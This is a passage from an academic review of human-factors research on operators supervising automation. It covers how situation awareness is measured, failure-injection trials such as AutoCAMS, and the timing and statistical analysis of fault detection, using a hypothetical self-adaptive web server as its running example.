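De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, cited the lower correlations as evidence that the field relies on invalid constructs. A construct is a quantity, such as intelligence or awareness, that researchers infer from measurements because they can't observe it directly. Endsley and Sasangohar responded to this broader attack on their field in 2025, and also answered Bakdash's work. They object that Bakdash and colleagues ignored how particular aspects of awareness logically relate to particular aspects of performance. They repeat the figures of 89% and 0.46 without addressing how the filter produced them.

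They are right that averaging everything is a problem. If a study correlates ten kinds of knowledge with ten kinds of performance, most of the hundred correlations may be irrelevant and dilute the few that matter. But statistical significance is a poor test of relevance, because a relevant correlation can happen to be small and an irrelevant one large.

Researchers can address Endsley's concern by choosing which awareness scores to pair with which performance measures before they collect data. In a SWIM trial, they might predict that operators who know user satisfaction is suffering will be more likely to stop the server removals, and that knowing the number of active servers will make no difference. They would then report both results, whatever they turned out to be. A near-zero correlation for the first prediction would count against the idea that this kind of awareness helps operators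 catch faults.

### A mental state or only a label?

Some critics doubt that situation awareness explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that human-factors research is prone to "folk models", everyday explanations in scientific language. Their main example is complacency, the idea that reliable automation makes people careless. They object that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

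Applied to awareness, the first two complaints are that explanations based on it are circular. Suppose an operator lets the software remove four servers while the sensor is stuck. An investigator concludes that the operator had lost situation awareness and cites the removal of the four servers as evidence. The diagnosis only restates what happened, and no fact about the incident could contradict it. Dekker and Hollnagel suggest that researchers focus less on uncertain, inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

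Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defend situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as constructs distinct from performance. They argue that evidence can refute claims about these constructs, and that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological signals and self-reports, supplemented by computer models.

The defence against the charge of circularity is convincing as long as researchers measure awareness separately from the outcome. A freeze-probe score comes from the operator's answers, so the awareness it indicates can differ from what the operator's actions suggest. An operator may know that users are waiting 1.5 seconds and still leave the software alone, or may get every query wrong but switch to manual control on a vague suspicion. The investigator's reasoning is circular because it has no independent evidence of awareness.

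The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is harder to dismiss. Whether evidence can refute a claim depends partly on how researchers treat unfavourable results. Bakdash and colleagues argue that if researchers may set aside every non-significant result as irrelevant, no set of results could show that awareness and performance are unrelated.

*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (de Winter, 2014) takes a position between the two camps. It proposes treating these constructs as mainly operational, which means that the measuring procedure largely defines what the score is. On this view, a SAGAT score in a SWIM trial is the percentage of a particular set of queries that an operator answered correctly, and it need not stand for a single quantity in the operator's mind. De Winter and Eisma (2024) similarly see nothing wrong with finding out whether an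 operator understands the task environment, but they object to presenting the result as a more coherent and predictive psychological entity than it is.

The operational view seems sufficient for testing explanations. Researchers need to know whether operators realised that the website was slow, and they can find out with a good query without settling what awareness is. But under this view, they can't assume that another instrument with "situation awareness" in its name measures the same thing.

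Correlations with performance won't settle the matter either. In their 2025 reply, de Winter and Eisma accept the correlation of 0.26 but point out that almost any kind of self-report measure correlates with performance at between 0.2 and 0.5. They add that a single self-rating of awareness appears to predict performance about as well as an elaborate test like SAGAT. But the reasons could be different, because an operator who rates their own awareness after a session may give a high rating because the session went well.

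De Winter and Eisma want researchers to find out how much low awareness differs from being distracted or forgetful. One method is to measure each trait in several ways. If awareness is distinct, two different tests of awareness should agree more closely with each other than either does with a test of forgetfulness.

### Why raising awareness may not improve intervention

Even a strong correlation between awareness scores and performance across operators would not show whether an explanation that raises awareness also helps operators catch faults, because experience could improve both. Suppose experienced operators answer 80% of awareness queries correctly and catch 70% of faults, while novices answer 50% and catch 30%. If an explanation raised the novices' query score to 80%, they would still lack the experienced operators' habit of comparing the request rate with the response time, and they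 might still catch only 30% of faults.

Intervening can also, in turn, improve an operator's awareness score. An operator who has already switched to manual control has to follow the servers closely, and so will do better at the next freeze.

An explanation may also raise operators' awareness of the software but not of the website. Operators who understand the situation correctly may still choose a correction that doesn't last. Bakdash and colleagues warn in their 2022 review that interventions that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

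### Awareness as a step between explanation and intervention

It is therefore better to treat awareness as a possible mediator, a step through which an explanation affects what the operator does. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect passes through that step. In its simplest form it uses two equations,

$$M = i_1 + aX + e_1$$

$$Y = i_2 + c'X + bM + e_2$$

where $X$ is 1 for operators who receive explanations and 0 for the others, $M$ is awareness, and $Y$ is whether the operator catches the fault. The constants $i_1$ and $i_2$ are starting levels, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are everything the equations leave out. The coefficient $a$ is the effect of explanations on awareness, and $b$ is the effect of awareness on catching the fault. Their product $ab$ is the indirect effect, while $c'$ is the direct effect, which covers every other route. The total effect is $ab + c'$.

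An invented example shows why a trial needs all of these quantities.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who understand that the site is slow | 40% | 60% |
| Catch rate among those who understand | 70% | 60% |
| Catch rate among those who don't | 20% | 10% |
| Catch rate overall | 40% | 40% |

Explanations raise awareness by 20 percentage points, and in both groups aware operators catch the fault 50 points more often than unaware ones. The indirect effect is therefore a gain of $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$, or 10 points. But explanations also make all operators more willing to leave the software alone, which lowers the catch rate by 10 points. The two effects cancel, so measuring only awareness would wrongly suggest that explanations help operators catch faults.

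To estimate these effects, researchers first have to assign explanations at random. This allows fair comparisons of awareness and overall catch rates, but not a fair estimate of $b$, because nobody assigned operators to understand the fault. Those who understood it may have been more experienced or more alert. Researchers can measure such differences beforehand and adjust for them, though they may miss some. A stronger design also varies awareness separately, for instance by giving a random half of each group a display that shows when each sensor reading last changed. That display could still affect intervention in other ways, such as making operators more suspicious of the software.

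Researchers can also give each operator several faults and check whether operators catch the faults they understand more often than the ones they don't. Comparing each operator's results across faults removes the effect of stable differences between operators, such as experience. However, once operators have met one fault, they will be looking for others.

The queries also have to come after the explanation and before the intervention, or they can't measure a step between the two. If the freeze comes ten minutes after the sensor sticks, the quickest operators will already have acted, and dropping them from the analysis would remove the people who supervised best. An early freeze avoids this but may alert operators to the fault, so researchers should estimate the total effect from runs without freezes and only the indirect effect from runs with them.

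A study needs about 114 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26 with the usual two-sided test. That is nearly five times the median of 24 in the papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-examined. A mediation analysis usually needs even more participants because it has to estimate two links in the chain. When researchers can recruit only a few dozen operators, they would do better to make the catch rate the main outcome and use the awareness answers to investigate why individual operators missed the fault.

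## Trials that inject automation failures

Real faults are rare, and it is often unclear afterwards when they began or what the operator could have seen. Researchers therefore use failure injection to measure how many operators catch a fault. They make the automation fail at a time they choose and record what the operator does.

### Building the trial

The automation has to work correctly for a while before the fault begins. People new to a system tend to check everything, so a fault in the first minute would be a poor test of how they supervise software they have learned to rely on. The simulator logs when the fault begins, although deciding which moment counts as the start takes some thought when a fault develops slowly.

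Operators also need a way to find the fault without relying on the automation's own account. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the automated system received a faulty sensor signal that the pilots' instruments did not show. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, imagine a person watching that signal. It indicated a dangerously steep angle from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, so someone who understood flying would have concluded that the sensor was broken. If a trial hides the evidence in the same way, a missed fault can't show how carefully the operator was checking. A control group that does the job without automation is a useful safeguard, because if its members can't find the fault either, the fault is too hard to find.

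Operators also need a second task. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude that people neglect to check automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people monitored an automatic system for failures while doing a second task. Mental arithmetic made them worse at detecting failures, but a second tracking task, done by hand, did not. Supervising SWIM mostly involves reading numbers and thinking about them, so answering customers' emails would probably compete with it more than a task that needs only quick clicks.

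Finally, researchers need a rule for when the trial ends, and participants shouldn't be able to guess it. The trial might end when the operator makes a decision, when the damage passes a set limit, or after a fixed time. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) told all participants to expect five 30-minute blocks, but half stopped after one block and the rest after four, so nobody could anticipate a last-minute surprise.

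### Lost automation and wrong automation

In some trials, such as the air traffic experiment by Kim and colleagues, operators are alerted when the automation stops working. These trials measure how well people take over, since nobody has to discover the failure. With the stuck sensor, SWIM's software keeps adapting and producing explanations, and the operator has to notice that something is wrong. Researchers who study automated driving call this a silent failure. Wang and He (2026) describe a vehicle that misperceives the road but keeps driving without prompting the driver to take control.

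Automation can also stop working without an obvious sign. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study in which Vreuls and colleagues made autopilots fail during final approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered slowly off course. They missed fewer failures when they had a caution light. Presumably, the aircraft looks normal for a while after the autopilot stops, whereas steering off course soon produces a visible error. Similarly, adaptation software in SWIM that has crashed on a quiet night looks the same as software that has no reason to change anything.

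Researchers who inject automation failures into trials have to specify what the operator can perceive as well as which component breaks. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that researchers have explained the term "automation failure" so little that there is confusion about which failures suit such experiments.

### The AutoCAMS plant

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of failure-injection trials with AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support plant in a space capsule. In the version that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, five subsystems automatically control oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine malfunctions can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. They include blocked, leaking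 and stuck-open valves, a defective sensor and a defective mixer valve.

When something breaks, a master alarm lights up and a clock starts. The operator has to identify the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the operator chose the wrong repair, the alarm stays red. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears about twice a minute.

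An automated aid comes in three versions. The simplest diagnoses the fault. The second also lists the necessary actions for the operator to carry out. The third carries them out itself once the operator confirms the diagnosis and plan. Broken valves and sensors are routine work, and the automation failure being studied is a wrong diagnosis from the aid. The master alarm still works, so the operator knows that the plant has a problem, and the trial tests whether they check the aid's diagnosis. The alarm makes this task easier than SWIM with a stuck sensor, where no alarm prompts the operator to check anything.

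The most useful feature of AutoCAMS is how it records checking. Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings an operator needs to confirm each diagnosis. For most faults this is two to four readings. The hardest also require two test interventions, such as changing a setting to see how the plant responds. The verification score is then

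$$V = \frac{\text{necessary checks made before the first repair order}}{\text{necessary checks for that fault}}$$

An operator who opens three of four necessary readings scores 0.75. This measure is more informative than asking operators whether they checked, but hiding the readings may change how operators behave. On an ordinary screen, an operator might notice an odd value without looking for it.

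### How many people followed the wrong diagnosis

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students learned to operate the plant in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test on it. On the second day they worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six malfunctions. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, 14 students continued without help and the other 42 each used one of the three aids. The aid diagnosed 18 malfunctions correctly, then misdiagnosed an extra one at the end of the fourth block. Following wrong advice is called a commission error.

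| Support | Average time to the correct repair order | Result when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Longer than with any aid | 1 of 14 misdiagnosed the same fault |
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 followed it |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 followed it |
| Diagnosis, list and execution | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 followed it |

When the aids were right, almost all diagnoses in the aided groups were correct, compared with 91% in the manual group. When the aids were wrong, 18 of 42 students followed them. The manual group's result shows that the fault was not unusually hard to identify. At these rates, people with an aid would make more correct diagnoses overall than people without one if the aid was wrong less than about one time in five. This is only a rough guide because people would become warier of an aid that often failed, and one wrong repair could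 do more harm than several slow ones.

Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in commission errors among the three aids. With 14 people per group, this is weak evidence that the type of aid makes no difference. In the group where half followed the wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from 23% to 77%.

The students had been warned to check each diagnosis, and while the aids worked, they made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average. This fell from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students with the most automated aid tended to skip the test interventions. Over time, everyone opened fewer readings that were relevant but not strictly necessary, which looks more like efficiency than neglect.

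In the last block, after the aids were switched off, students who had used the first two aids kept oxygen within range better than they had in the first block, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse. SWIM operators who only ever approve adaptations may similarly get too little practice at managing the servers themselves.

### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who followed the diagnosis spent the same time as usual.

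These participants may have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, or looked at the numbers without taking them in. To find out which, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, all using the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong. The student then had to say what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how those readings related to each other.

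Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped necessary checks, and five had made them all. Of those five, four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only one student knew about all the contradictory evidence and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

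This supports the idea of looking without seeing, but the evidence comes from only four people, and they may have forgotten what they saw. Critics raise the same problem with freeze probes. Forgetting doesn't seem to have been a general problem, since 73 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall what they had checked. However, those students had more reason to remember the readings, which had just shown them an error.

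The three false reports of a standard flow are especially relevant to explanations because the students remembered what the diagnosis would have led them to expect. An explanation in SWIM that begins "Response time is 0.1 seconds" might have the same effect on an operator who then glances at the other graphs. A log of the graphs the operator opened would make this look like full verification, so the log would need to be combined with a question or two right after the decision.

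### The first failure and later ones

A person's first automation failure differs from later ones because afterwards they know the automation can fail. Manzey and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by giving half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When all of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 who had already seen one followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. They reported this difference as significant (p < 0.03). An exact test, which is more suitable for such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.049, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

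The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Among students who worked through four blocks, those who experienced an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks during the session, and the others made 92.0%. The early-failure group's trust in the aid fell sharply, then slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but these students kept checking. A trust questionnaire given late in the session would have missed much of this change in behaviour.

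An earlier study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), found a much larger effect on missed alarms. Two groups of students learned to use the AutoCAMS aid, and both were warned that it could fail. For one group, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten malfunctions in training. In the main session, the aid gave nine correct alarms and then missed a malfunction. Among students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. By the second missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%, so a single failure removed nearly all of the difference.

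A trial that injects five faults per operator and averages the results mostly measures operators whom earlier faults have already put on guard. An explanation that makes operators complacent could impair their response to the first fault but show no harm on the next four.

The caution people learn can be specific, though. At the end of the session, the aid in Bahner and colleagues' study gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. People who had experienced missed alarms watched the plant more closely between alarms, but they weren't more likely to check diagnoses. Similarly, a SWIM operator who has caught a stuck sensor may still be unprepared for a command that never reaches its server. A trial could therefore learn more from each operator by including one fault of each kind, in an order that varies between operators. The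 researchers would have to test whether the second fault still came as a surprise.

A first failure does not always make people more careful. General Aviation News (2009) quotes a researcher who was shocked to find that people using higher levels of air traffic automation were still slower to detect a second failure. She seems to be describing the experiment in *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, in which 72 participants used one of four levels of automation. The first failure may have helped all the groups without closing the gap between them.

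Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes in a person's workload, tiredness and trust predict how well they respond to automation failures, which required more than one failure per person. In their study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 204 students directed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions, in which the automation missed 6 of 30 conflicts between aircraft. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload was higher than their own average. They resolved more when their trust was higher than usual, the opposite of what we would expect if trust bred complacency. However, the automation missed one conflict in five, so the students had good reason to keep watching.

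### Rarity, warnings and participants

The failure rate of automation should affect how closely people watch it. Gawron cites experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people detected a smaller share of failures when the automation was more reliable. But in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the number of correct diagnoses the aid gave before the final failure, 5 or 20, made no significant difference. Among students who had experienced no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 did so after 20. Perhaps another hour or two of good performance matters little once people have decided that an aid is reliable. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real work, habits of relying on automation develop over months and years, far longer than any laboratory trial.

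Warnings seem to have limited effect. Everyone in these AutoCAMS trials heard that the aid could be wrong, yet nearly half of those in the first experiment still followed it. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from relying too much on decision aids. That may be right, but the later AutoCAMS results suggest that training can reduce the problem if it includes a real failure. In a trial of explanations, both groups should get the same warning and practice, or the researchers won't know whether the explanations made the difference.

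In another experiment that Gawron describes, participants who monitored engines by hand detected 70% of malfunctions, while those with an automated monitor detected less than 40%. Even pilots detected less than 60% with the automated monitor. Students are probably adequate for comparing two displays if they learn the system well enough to recognise a fault, but their results are a poor basis for predicting how often a professional would miss one.

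Trials with the same plant and similar students give very different numbers. Manzey and colleagues report that the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75% across their group's earlier studies (the 75% is the 74% above, rounded up). Researchers testing SWIM therefore need a control group in the same trial and shouldn't compare their catch rate with a published one.

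### Realism and repeatability

To compare operators fairly, researchers want each one to face the same fault in the same circumstances, but real failures are messier. According to van Paassen and colleagues, Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to handle a failure of the system behind the two crashes with a standard checklist procedure. In the accidents, the faulty instruments also set off many other alarms, which the pilots were already busy diagnosing. A trial that injected only the nose-down commands would have made the problem look much easier than it was.

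Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the existing data on human performance are suitable for design decisions in complex work. Their doubt applies to AutoCAMS, where each fault has known symptoms and one correct repair. But in a fully realistic trial, no two operators would face the same problem, so it would be hard to tell what caused a difference between two groups.

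SWIM lets researchers replay identical traffic for every operator, but operators may respond to it differently. If one operator has already lowered the dimmer when the sensor sticks, the fault will degrade the website's performance less than it would for one who has changed nothing. Researchers can trigger the fault when the system reaches a certain state, for instance when traffic is rising, the dimmer is at 1 and ten servers are running, or they can restore that state at the beginning of each segment. They could then run a more realistic trial with a smaller group of working engineers, letting the fault cause the many secondary alerts it usually would.

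### A fault catalogue for SWIM

The table proposes one fault for each phase of the adaptation loop, so that a trial covers more than the stuck sensor.

| Stage | Injected fault | What the explanation might say | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The response-time reading sticks at 0.1 seconds while traffic rises | "Response time is well under the limit. Removing one server." | Request rate and how busy the servers are |
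| Analysis | The software's model of server capacity is outdated | "Eight servers can handle 96 requests a second. Removing the ninth." | Response time rises after the removal |
| Planning | Someone has entered the weight on user satisfaction as 0.4 instead of 4 | "Removing one server improves the overall score." | Response time exceeds the limit in the operator's instructions |
| Execution | A command to add a server never arrives | "Traffic is rising. Added one server." | The number of running servers doesn't change |

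In the analysis fault, the software assumes that each server can handle 12 requests a second, but the limit fell to 8 when a new version of the website made each page more demanding. At 90 requests a second, the software calculates that it needs eight servers when it needs twelve. All the sensors work, so the operator can see the damage, but only after the software makes the change.

The planning fault is harder to score fairly. A fall in the satisfaction term from 0.5 to −0.5 subtracts four points with the correct weight but only 0.4 with the wrong one, so the software will readily let pages load slowly to save money. An operator might assume that the owners want this. The instructions therefore have to state a firm limit on response time, and the fault has to push the site clearly past it.

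The execution fault takes a minute to show, because a new server takes that long to start and a lost command looks exactly like a successful one until then. An operator who intervenes during that minute is either guessing or has noticed that no server is starting up.

Van Paassen and colleagues would call the sensor and execution faults basic failures, in which a component doesn't do its job. The outdated model is closer to what they call design-induced failure, where the automation works as programmed in circumstances its designers didn't foresee. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that classifying failures will directly improve matters, but sees a use for it in testing and evaluation. Classification matters in a trial of explanations because the choice of faults can decide the result. An explanation that listed the weights would expose the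 planning fault almost at once, while an explanation of the stuck-sensor decision repeats the false reading. Researchers who used only the planning fault would probably conclude that explanations help, but they might conclude that explanations do harm if they used only the stuck sensor.

Each fault also needs a sound counterpart with the same message, like the justified server removal at three in the morning.

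### When the evidence fails too

A stuck sensor corrupts both the adaptation and its explanation. Researchers at the University of Western Australia studied a similar problem in simulated air traffic control, using 192 participants and a single automation failure. One kind of automation highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would pass close to each other, and participants resolved the conflicts themselves. A second kind resolved conflicts automatically. Some participants had only one kind, and others had both.

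The comparison group had automatic resolution without highlighting, and the resolution failed. Participants who had both highlighting and resolution detected the resolution failure 23.6 seconds faster than this group when the highlighting still worked, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. When both failed together, the miss rate was 15 points higher than in the comparison group. It was 42 points higher among participants who had only highlighting when it failed. The researchers suggest that participants relied too much on the highlighting to know where to look.

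If the four groups were the same size, the 8-point benefit amounts to about four people and the 15-point harm to about seven, so neither figure is precise. Highlighting also differs from an explanation because it directs attention without giving reasons. Still, the pattern is consistent with people treating a second display as a substitute for checking.

Suppose SWIM had a red light for overloaded servers. If the light depended on how busy the servers were, it would come on while the response-time sensor was stuck and contradict the explanation. If it depended on response time, it would stay off, because it would rely on the same broken sensor as the explanation. The operator might then take the unlit light and the reassuring explanation as independent signs that nothing was wrong.

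A trial could test this by giving operators either explanations or none, and injecting either a fault that leaves the quoted readings correct, such as the outdated model, or one that corrupts them, such as the stuck sensor. Explanations might raise the catch rate for the first fault and lower it for the second, so researchers who reported only the average could find no effect.

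## Timing the detection of a failure

An operator who catches the stuck sensor in two minutes helps the website far more than one who takes twenty, so a trial has to record when operators notice a failure as well as whether they do. Detection latency is the time from a stated starting event to the first sign that the operator has noticed the failure. Researchers have to define the starting event and what counts as a sign of noticing, and decide how to count operators who never notice.

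### When the clock starts and stops

The table follows one invented operator through the stuck-sensor fault. At first the reading happens to be correct, so nothing is wrong, but then traffic climbs.

| Event | What happens | Seconds since fault onset | Seconds since first symptom | Seconds since first wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault onset | The sensor sticks | 0 | | |
| First visible symptom | Requests are up by a quarter and the reading hasn't moved | 150 | 0 | |
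| First wrong action | The software removes a server | 180 | 30 | 0 |
| First sign of noticing | The operator checks how busy the servers are | 230 | 80 | 50 |
| Correct diagnosis | The operator tells a colleague that the sensor is stuck | 270 | 120 | 90 |
| Correct action | The operator switches to manual and lowers the dimmer | 290 | 140 | 110 |
| Recovery | Replacement servers are running and pages load normally | 360 | 210 | 180 |

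This operator's detection latency is 230, 80 or 50 seconds, depending on where the clock starts. Stopping the clock at the correct action instead would give 290, 140 or 110 seconds.

If every operator faces the same replayed traffic, timing from a different event shifts every detection time by the same number of seconds, so the gap between two groups stays the same in seconds but changes as a percentage. Someone who notices 20 seconds later than this operator is 9% slower when timed from fault onset and 40% slower when timed from the first wrong action. Reporting differences in seconds is therefore safer.

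The starting point for timing matters more when researchers compare different faults. A lost command to add a server, for example, has no visible symptom for the first minute. Timing from the first visible symptom is fairer, because timing from fault onset would make operators look a minute slower than they were. In a trial of explanations, the time of the system's first wrong action is also worth recording, since the first misleading explanation appears with it. Some operators will notice the fault before then, so their latency from that point will be negative. Researchers should keep these negative values in the analysis, because these operators supervised best.

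Other experiments measure time from an alarm. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) describes an experiment in which 22 students watched nine readings from a simulated vessel that a computer held in position, and a loud alarm signalled when to act. A display that pointed out recent changes helped them regain awareness after an interruption, but raised their workload when they had not been interrupted. A list of recent changes might likewise help a SWIM operator who has been answering emails. But because of the alarm, the experiment can't show whether such a list would help anyone notice a stuck sensor.

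The end of the interval, when the operator notices the fault, is just as hard to time. A button marked "something looks wrong" gives an exact time, but it also reminds operators to look for faults. Opening a graph is a less intrusive sign, but an operator may open the same graph every few minutes out of habit. Researchers could check how often each operator opened the graph before the fault, and ask afterwards why they opened it when they did.

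A shorter latency is not always a better result. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, automated steering failed without warning on bends, sometimes mildly and sometimes severely. Drivers reacted more slowly to the milder failures but took over with more time to spare before the car would have left the road. Latency alone would make those safer takeovers look worse. In SWIM, the equivalent of this spare time is how long the operator had left before real response times passed the 0.75-second limit, or how long response times had already been over it.

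### Operators who never notice

Some operators won't have noticed the fault when the trial ends. Statisticians call their detection times censored, because the researchers know only that each time is longer than the limit. Leaving these operators out of the analysis can reverse the result.

Suppose two groups of ten operators face the stuck sensor, with a limit of 300 seconds. In group A nine operators detect it, after 80 seconds on average. In group B five detect it, after 50 seconds on average. Among those who detected the fault, group B looks 30 seconds faster. If each miss counts as 300 seconds, the averages are

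$$\frac{9 \times 80 + 1 \times 300}{10} = 102 \qquad \frac{5 \times 50 + 5 \times 300}{10} = 175$$

and group B is 73 seconds slower. Group B could easily be the operators with explanations. A few of them read the message, see at once that it contradicts the request rate and act, while the message reassures the rest.

The averages of 102 and 175 seconds are minimums, since the people who missed the fault might have needed an hour to find it. They also depend on the time limit. With a limit of 600 seconds and no further detections, they would be 132 and 325 seconds. Researchers therefore have to choose the limit in advance, preferably basing it on something practical, such as when most customers would have left the site.

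A survival curve plots the proportion of operators who have not yet detected the fault at each moment, so it starts at 100% and steps down with every detection. Suppose the detection times in group A are 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100, 130 and 160 seconds, and those in group B are 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90. After 30 seconds, nine of the ten operators in A and eight of the ten in B have yet to notice the fault. After 60 seconds, six remain in each group, and after 200 seconds, one remains in A and five in B. The curves show that group B was slightly ahead at first and then stalled, which neither average reveals. The area under each curve up to 300 seconds equals the earlier average, 102 seconds for A and 175 for B.

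The curve can also include operators whose sessions end early, for example because the simulator crashes. The usual formula, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of operators who detect the fault at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still watching just before. In group A, six of the ten are still watching after 60 seconds. If one of them loses the simulator at 65 seconds, five remain, and one of those detects the fault at 70. The estimate becomes $0.6 \times (1 - \tfrac{1}{5}) = 0.48$. The operator with the broken simulator counts for as long as they took part.

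This works only if the reason for leaving is unrelated to how soon the person would have noticed the failure. That condition is not met when an operator gives up because the site has become unmanageable, or lowers the dimmer for some other reason and the symptoms fade because the servers can then handle the load. Researchers should record such cases separately from ordinary misses.

Ten operators per group is also too few. An exact test comparing nine detections with five gives a p-value of about 0.14, so a gap this large could well be due to chance.

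### Speed and accuracy

Operators can shorten their detection latency by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, or even by objecting to every server removal. To interpret a latency, researchers therefore also need to know how often operators raise the alarm when nothing is wrong.

*The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) plots detection speed and accuracy on the same graph. Five students on a flight-training course either steered a cursor after a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. Occasionally the computer changed how the cursor responded to control, and the students pulled a trigger if they noticed. An undetected change lasted six seconds. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned the autopilot so that its errors were about as large as each student's own.

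All five students detected changes faster when they were steering. Wickens and Kessel describe manual detection as generally superior because it was much faster and only slightly less accurate. But their accuracy score combines detections with false alarms, and steering compares less well on detections alone. With no second task, the five students caught an average of about 48% of the changes when steering and 69% when watching the autopilot. False alarms were slightly rarer when they steered, at about 12% of the six-second intervals without a change, compared with 14%. A missed change has no latency, so the average detection time for steering covers a smaller share of the changes, as in group B.

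Wickens and Kessel suggest that people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. Waiting improves the decision only up to a point, because the changed behaviour starts to seem normal. An operator who has seen a response time of 0.1 seconds for half an hour may similarly stop finding it odd.

### Out of the loop

Wickens and Kessel ran their experiment to resolve a disagreement between two earlier studies. In Young's study, people who only watched a system took two to five times as long to detect a change as people who were controlling it. Ephrath later found the opposite in a simulated landing task, where people missed fewer failures, and detected them sooner, on the part that an autopilot handled. Ephrath argued that flying by hand left people with less attention to spare. Wickens and Kessel tested this explanation by adding a second tracking task. It made detection worse by about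 the same amount whether people were steering or watching, so workload alone doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

The faster manual detection in the early autopilot studies has been attributed mainly to touch and movement, because people who are steering can feel their own corrections change. Operators of SWIM get no such signal, whether they set the number of servers themselves or leave it to the software. These studies are therefore weak evidence about supervising software.

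A 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris is closer to the work of a SWIM operator because it involved decisions rather than steering. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, helped people with a navigation task and then failed. Afterwards, people were slower to decide for themselves, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. The amount of control people had kept affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. Researchers call an operator "out of the loop" when, after leaving a task to automation, the person is slow or unable to detect a failure and take over.

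The effect depends on which part of the work the automation does. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a demanding control task with various divisions of labour. Automating the execution of decisions helped them most while the automation worked, but it harmed their recovery when it failed. Automating the choice between options raised their awareness and lowered their workload, but improved performance only slightly. SWIM's software both chooses and executes, so an operator could in principle be more aware of the situation but recover less well from a failure.

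### The degree of automation

The degree of automation is how much of the work the automation does, from gathering information to carrying out the action. Many researchers expect a higher degree to help while the automation works and to hurt when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and others tested it in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

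For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if every step up in automation improves the result and −1 if every step makes it worse.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | p-value (one-sided) |
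|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

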